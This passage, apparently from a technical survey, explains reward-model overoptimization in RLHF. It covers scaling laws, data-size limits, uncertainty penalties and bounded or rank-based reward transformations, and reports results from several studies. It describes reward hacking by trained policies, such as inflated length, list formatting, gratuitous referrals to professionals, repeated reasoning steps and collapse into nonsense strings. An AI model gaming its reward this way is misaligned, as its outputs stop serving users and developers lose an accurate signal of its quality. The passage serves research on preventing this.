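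The same type of curve also fits training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to GPT-4 win rates. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula.

Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during policy training should move the peak. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold reward of b·d·log k if a and b stay constant and each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d. Going from one round to three would add as much as going from three to nine. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found a broadly similar pattern, in which overoptimization shrank over successive rounds but the improvement levelled off after about three. Restarting from the original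 policy in every round was the most robust method.

### How much the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simple model in which responses have independent Gaussian gold rewards with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

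where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit in K is the Gaussian trade-off curve from the previous section. The limit in M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of N Gaussian values is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. They recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM). Returns from more data diminish rapidly. With p = 1, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises the limit in M by only 2.6%.

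The bound describes the best possible use of the data, and maximum likelihood may fall well short of it. Aouad and colleagues' proxy is each response's expected gold reward given all the comparisons, so a response that nobody has compared gets an average score. With this proxy, every policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward, so overoptimization doesn't occur on average. The theorem explains why a larger KL budget eventually stops helping, but the decline in gold reward must come from errors that this proxy doesn't make, such as a large score based on a single label.

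Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had the gold model label 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, in a single pass. They then optimised on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using either best-of-n sampling or reweighting the sampled responses by the exponential of their scores, which gives the optimal KL-penalised policy for that sample. They recorded the highest gold reward over a range of optimisation strengths.

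The table shows how well four functions of M explain the peak gold reward in best-of-n sampling with the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy. R² is the share of variance explained, and each fit uses ten reward models.

| Function of M | R², noiseless labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

Aouad and colleagues generated the noisy labels by drawing each choice from a Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The predicted trend persisted, though the fit was slightly looser. They suggest that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

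These results rule out linear and square-root growth, but for the smallest proxy they don't distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fit significantly better. Because the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, the results also measure the value of covering more topics.

### Has anyone varied the scale alone?

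No published experiment appears to multiply one reward model's scores by several constants, train a policy on each version at the same β, and compare the gold rewards. Gao and colleagues came closest by testing different KL penalties, since multiplying β by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the scores by that constant. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a larger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. This result is consistent with uniform inflation only moving the policy along the curve, but Gao and colleagues warn that it could be sensitive to training settings.

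Other experiments don't isolate the effect of scale. Gao and colleagues trained a reward model for four epochs instead of one and found no change in gold score. The extra epochs probably enlarged the margins, but scale doesn't affect best-of-n sampling and barely affects reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Aouad and colleagues chose the best optimisation strength for each proxy, which cancels the effect of any uniform inflation. Hong and colleagues' reward models with and without the batch sum-to-zero penalty differed in ranking as well as scale. Evidence for uneven inflation in neural reward models is also indirect, because nobody seems to have tracked scores for rarely and frequently compared responses separately as training continued.

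### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

If errors on rare responses cause the damage, developers could lower the score of any response about which the reward model is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how much to subtract. They replace each score by a distribution of possible rewards with mean μ and variance σ². An imaginary adversary may shift this distribution to lower the expected reward, but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The worst case is

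−β · log E[e^(−r/β)].

For a Gaussian distribution, the adversary lowers the mean by σ²/β and pays σ²/(2β), so the corrected reward is

μ − σ²/(2β).

In the three-response example, suppose the third response has a score of 8 with a standard deviation of 3, and the other two scores are almost certain. At β = 1, the third response's corrected score is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5, and the correction raises the optimal policy's true reward from 0.04 to 0.62.

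The general formula connects three common ways of combining the scores of an ensemble of reward models. It approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. The Gaussian version is the mean minus the variance times a coefficient. Developers usually tune this coefficient by hand, but here it equals 1/(2β).

The Gaussian version can be too pessimistic when β is small. If eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2, the mean is 1.2 and the variance 2.56. At β = 0.25, the corrected reward is −3.9, lower than any of the ten scores, while the general formula gives −1.6. The variance is also hard to estimate. Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at about 71% with five models.

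The correction also depends on reward scale. Doubling every possible reward doubles μ but quadruples σ²/(2β), so the correction stays the same size relative to μ only if β doubles too. The variance must also reflect real uncertainty. If all members of an ensemble make the same mistake, their scores agree and the correction leaves the mistake in place. Hahami and colleagues give no experiments. Under a different Bayesian interpretation, they derive the same term with a plus sign, which would reward uncertainty, so the minus sign reflects a decision to guard against errors.

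Zhu and colleagues earlier tested a related correction that subtracts a confidence width from each maximum likelihood score. Its theoretical guarantee requires bounded scores and enough comparisons involving the best response. In their simulation with unbounded scores, the corrected rewards still led to overoptimization, because subtracting a finite amount can't offset a score that grows without bound.

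Too much pessimism can also lower performance. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) compared policies by their peak gold reward on held-out prompts. A standard robust method, which maximises the worst plausible reward, reached only 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. Their own method, which minimises the worst plausible regret, reached 1.43. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same plausible scores. The size of the plausible errors is in reward units, so developers who use this method would have to adjust that size whenever the reward scale drifts.

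### Why guarantees grow exponentially with the reward range

Theoretical guarantees for preference learning often contain a factor of about exp(R_max), where R_max is the largest possible reward. The factor arises because the logistic curve is flat at its ends, so a small error in a preference probability there becomes a large error in the reward margin, as in Sun and colleagues' error bound. The error is multiplied by about 5 at a margin of 1, 150 at a margin of 5, and 22,000 at a margin of 10. For a large margin R, the multiplier is close to e^R.

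A one-point difference in reward margin takes more comparisons to detect when the margins are large. Telling a true margin of 1 from a margin of 0 at two standard errors takes about 19 comparisons. Telling a margin of 6 from a margin of 5 takes about 1,500, because the preference probabilities are much closer together, at 99.75% and 99.33%.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives an error bound for the Bradley-Terry model with a factor of only e, as expected if reward differences are at most 1. The bound still depends exponentially on the size of reward differences, but this assumption hides that dependence.

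R_max refers to true rewards, measured in units of annotators' noise, so inflated scores don't make the underlying problem harder. They can still weaken the guarantee, because the proofs also depend on a limit on the learned scores. If true margins never exceed 3 but the reward model may produce margins of up to 20, the factor is multiplied by e¹⁷, or about 24 million. Such guarantees describe the worst case, and a reward model may do much better on the pairs that matter.

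*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) tries to remove the exponential factor by changing how the algorithm explores while collecting preferences. The choice of pairs matters for the same reason Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses of similar quality.

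## Bounding the reward during reinforcement learning

Developers can also transform the scores before training the policy, without changing the reward model. Multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as changing the KL penalty weight β. A nonlinear transformation can limit how much the policy gains from an extreme score, which no choice of β can do. A ceiling on the reward also removes the heavy upper tail that makes the KL penalty ineffective in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

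The offset of each prompt's scores is arbitrary, so most of these methods subtract r_ref, the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and apply the curve to the centred score c = r − r_ref. If the reward model is calibrated, σ(c) is the share of annotators who prefer the new response to the reference response.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive their transformation from a goal for the trained policy. They call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference response, and they want the policy to produce what the reference policy produces when its response is good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is proportional to

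π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y).

Raising the probability to the power 1/β makes the strength of this reweighting adjustable. The optimal policy for a reward u with a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref · exp(u/β), so the two policies match if u = log P(good | x, y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, P(good | x, y) is σ(r − r_ref), which gives

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed, for a comparison that the new response wins against the reference response.

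| Centred score c | Log-sigmoid reward | Slope | Sigmoid reward σ(c) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The log-sigmoid reward has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. It rises as fast as the raw score when a response is far below the reference response and flattens above it, so training concentrates on improving poor responses. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by 10, relative to the reference policy. Training on the log-sigmoid reward multiplies that ratio by only 1.01.

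The logarithm is useful when developers add several rewards, because adding log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities. If annotators judge each quality independently for a given response, the sum is the log-probability that the response is good in every respect. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both of two qualities with one that does so 45% and 99% of the time. The raw log-odds add up to 4.4 for both, so training on their sum favours neither. With the log-sigmoid reward, the products of the probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45, which favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

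Reward scale still matters for responses that score below the reference, where the reward has no lower bound. If one reward model's scores are five times as large as another's, a response that scores well below both references loses about five times as much reward under the first model as under the second.

### Results with the log-sigmoid reward

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 220 million parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and used PPO to optimise a small PaLM 2 model. For helpfulness, r_ref was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal.

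They varied β and compared policies at equal KL. Policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward won more often at every KL, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. Uniform rescaling would only have moved the policy along the same curve, so this is good evidence that the shape of the reward matters. (The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller one's errors, but the PaLM 2 judge had not.)

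At about the same KL, the log-sigmoid policies gave fewer responses with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, both of which the reward models favoured.

Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Centring alone made no difference, as expected, because it only shifts the scores. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw scores, because an arbitrary zero point can put one prompt's responses on the flat part of the curve and another's on the steep part.

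Wang and colleagues combined helpfulness and harmlessness by summing log-sigmoid rewards, and compared this with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. They counted a response as a win if it beat the starting policy's median on both qualities. The log-sigmoid sum did better in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 responses. The log-sigmoid transformation can't change how a single reward model ranks responses, so the gain in best-of-n sampling must come from how the two rewards combine.

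### Preference as Reward

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drop the logarithm and use σ(r − r_ref) itself as the reward, averaged over the reference responses if there are several. This method, which they call Preference as Reward, estimates how often the new response would beat one from the reference policy. Azar and colleagues had already noted that reinforcement learning on this probability would optimise the same objective as IPO, but they looked for a method that used less compute and needed neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

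One of Fu and colleagues' two reasons for the sigmoid is that very large rewards make the predictions of PPO's value function unstable, which leads to erratic policy updates. They prove that if every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This limit is very loose. It equals one million at their setting of γ = 0.999, but if we ignore the KL penalty, the only reward is a number between 0 and 1 at the last token, so the variance can't exceed 1/4.

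The other reason is that the sigmoid is steepest near zero, where centred scores begin because training starts from the reference policy. The slope then shrinks as the scores rise into a range where the reward model is less reliable. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the predicted preference σ(c) tracked the win rate measured by a separate language model only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a centred score of only 1.4.

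They also tried other S-shaped curves. Centred versions achieved higher win rates than uncentred ones. A steeper curve shifted to the right, σ(3(c − 3)), has almost no slope at c = 0. The policy trained with it learned slowly at first, then overoptimized after its reward had risen abruptly and levelled off.

### A comparison of nine rewards

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. Their reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each final policy's AlpacaEval 2.0 responses with the starting model's, and to grade responses to MT-bench. The win rates below are adjusted for response length.

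| Reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardised: (r − μ)/s | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to μ ± s | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Squared penalty in reward-model training | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Separate output for length (ODIN) | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Averaged weights of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
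| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max: (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Here μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and r_min and r_max are their running minimum and maximum. The policies near 0% had collapsed. One response from a policy trained on raw scores was a meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms.

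The table shows policies at the end of the epoch, when they had already been overoptimized. The differences would be smaller if training stopped earlier, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Preference as Reward, does little to improve the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that the win rate stays high for longer, so it matters less when training stops. When they trained the three best methods for a second epoch, the win rates of min-max scaling and WARM fell, while that of Preference as Reward stayed fairly stable. Preference as Reward worked about as well with one reference response as with ten.

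### Why some bounds failed

Standardising the scores divides them all by the same number at any given moment, so it doesn't limit the reward for an extreme response. Clipping does set a limit, but that limit depends on running statistics. If the policy's average score rises from 0 to 10 while s stays at 1, the limit rises from 1 towards 11, and the policy can keep gaining reward by raising its scores.

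Min-max scaling is also linear and uses running statistics, yet it did well, probably in part because it divides by a larger number. The range of 33,000 normally distributed scores is about eight standard deviations, so min-max scaling makes the rewards about an eighth as large as standardising does. At the same β, the KL penalty is then about eight times as strong relative to the reward. The divisor also grows whenever the policy reaches a new highest score.

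Preference as Reward also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Near c = 0, the sigmoid is close to 0.5 + c/4, so using it affects the optimal policy in the same way as quadrupling the KL coefficient β with raw scores. The log-sigmoid reward, centred on the 85th percentile, has a slope between 0.5 and 1 for most responses at the start of training, at least twice the sigmoid's maximum. Fu and colleagues used a default β of 0.005, while Wang and colleagues used values from about 0.02 to 0.14 for the log-sigmoid reward in their helpfulness runs. The two reward models may have had different scales, but Fu and colleagues' weaker regularisation could explain why the log-sigmoid reward did poorly in their paper and well in Wang and colleagues'.

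The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the reward's shape from that of the KL penalty's strength. In Fu and colleagues' other runs, raising the KL coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Capping the reward at a fixed value such as 5 had a similar effect, especially with a lower cap. These runs show that limiting optimisation helps, but testing whether the sigmoid does better than a well-chosen β would require a comparison at equal KL, like that of Wang and colleagues.

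A bounded reward doesn't by itself keep the policy close to the reference policy. At β = 0.005, raising a response's reward from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies its odds under the optimal policy by e⁸⁰. The stability in these runs must come partly from the value function and from limited training.

Clipping can also be unimportant. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested six clipping ranges for a reward learned from worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy showed no clear trend. It was 54% with a range of −3 to 3, 52% with −10 to 10 and 58% without clipping. The method keeps training the reward model alongside the policy, so the reward model can correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit.

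A policy rewarded for individual reasoning steps can also collect more reward by repeating itself. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two remedies, one that caps each step's reward and one that bounds the change in reward from one step to the next.

### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between raw scores and Preference as Reward on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, raw scores led to overoptimization for Llama3.1-8B and both Gemma2 models, and the win rate of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model fell to zero. Preference as Reward prevented overoptimization in all three, but made little difference for Qwen3-4B, which was stable with either reward. Two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons and preferred the trained policy's response in 70.0% and 71.5% of them,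 close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

A2C, which also uses a value function, showed a similar pattern for the Gemma models. The smaller Gemma model ended with a win rate of 40% when trained on raw scores and about 74% with Preference as Reward.

The effect was smaller under GRPO, which has no value function. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with Preference as Reward. For Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues take the smaller effect as support for their view that much of the benefit comes from a more stable value function. GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, which removes the reward scale, so the sigmoid can change only the relative spacing of the scores within a group. DPO reached 74% for Llama3.1-8B, more than either reward under GRPO.

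### Saturation depends on reward scale

The sigmoid flattens once a response's reward model score is a fixed distance from the reference response's score. If the scale of those scores drifts, the shape of the reward changes too.

| Original centred score | Sigmoid | Sigmoid, scores × 10 | Log-sigmoid | Log-sigmoid, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.00 | −1.31 | −10.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.80 | −2.13 |
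| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.88 | −0.60 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | −0.31 | 0.00 |

If scores are ten times as large, the sigmoid becomes nearly a win-or-lose signal, and a response slightly better than the reference gets almost the same reward as an excellent one. Most responses lie on the flat parts of the curve from the start of training, so Fu and colleagues' second reason for choosing the sigmoid no longer holds. The log-sigmoid steeply penalizes responses that score below the reference and adds almost no reward for scoring further above it. If scores are a tenth as large, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line and the ceiling has little effect on ordinary responses.

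Fu and colleagues' curves included σ(2c) and σ(3c), which are equivalent to doubling and tripling the reward scale, but the curves do not establish how quickly the reward should saturate. Dividing the scores by a temperature fitted on held-out comparisons would at least make the sigmoid level off at the same preference probability for every reward model.

### Rewards based on rank

Another way to bound the reward is to use only the order of the scores. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, replace each score by the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that it beats. This reward lies between 0 and 1, and no increasing transformation of the scores can change it. If ties are negligible, it is uniformly distributed under the reference policy, whatever the reward model. (With many reference responses and greatly inflated scores, Preference as Reward approaches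 the same quantity.)

A given β then has the same effect for every reward model. For small β, the optimal policy's KL is about log(1/β) − 1, which is 1.3 nats at β = 0.1 and 3.6 nats at β = 0.01. With Gaussian raw scores, the same tenfold reduction in β would multiply the KL by 100.

Balashankar and colleagues estimated the ranks from 100 reference responses per prompt, which took about 29% of the total training time. A response that beats all 100 earns the maximum reward of 1, so a policy that reliably produces such responses cannot increase its reward further. For helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO on these ranks gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL than BOND, IPO or PPO on raw scores, and performed about as well as GRPO.

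*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses the same reward to fit the optimal policy directly, one response at a time. This requires the normalising constant Z(x), which is very hard to estimate from raw scores because rare high scores dominate it. By the paper's calculation, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples for standard normal scores and β = 0.1. With ranks, Z(x) is β(e^(1/β) − 1).

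Like GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, however, ranks discard the strength of preferences.

### Wrong rankings remain

In the earlier example with three responses, the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, but the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 8. The reference policy gives the third response 1% of the time. The table shows the optimal policy's true reward, with the first response as the reference for centring.

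| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Sigmoid | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Both transformations limit the damage from the inflated score. With the best choice of β, the log-sigmoid reward achieves nearly 0.78, the most that raw scores allow when the third response's score is only 2. But an increasing transformation doesn't change the order of the scores, so the third response still has the highest reward. As β approaches zero, all three policies converge to always giving that response.
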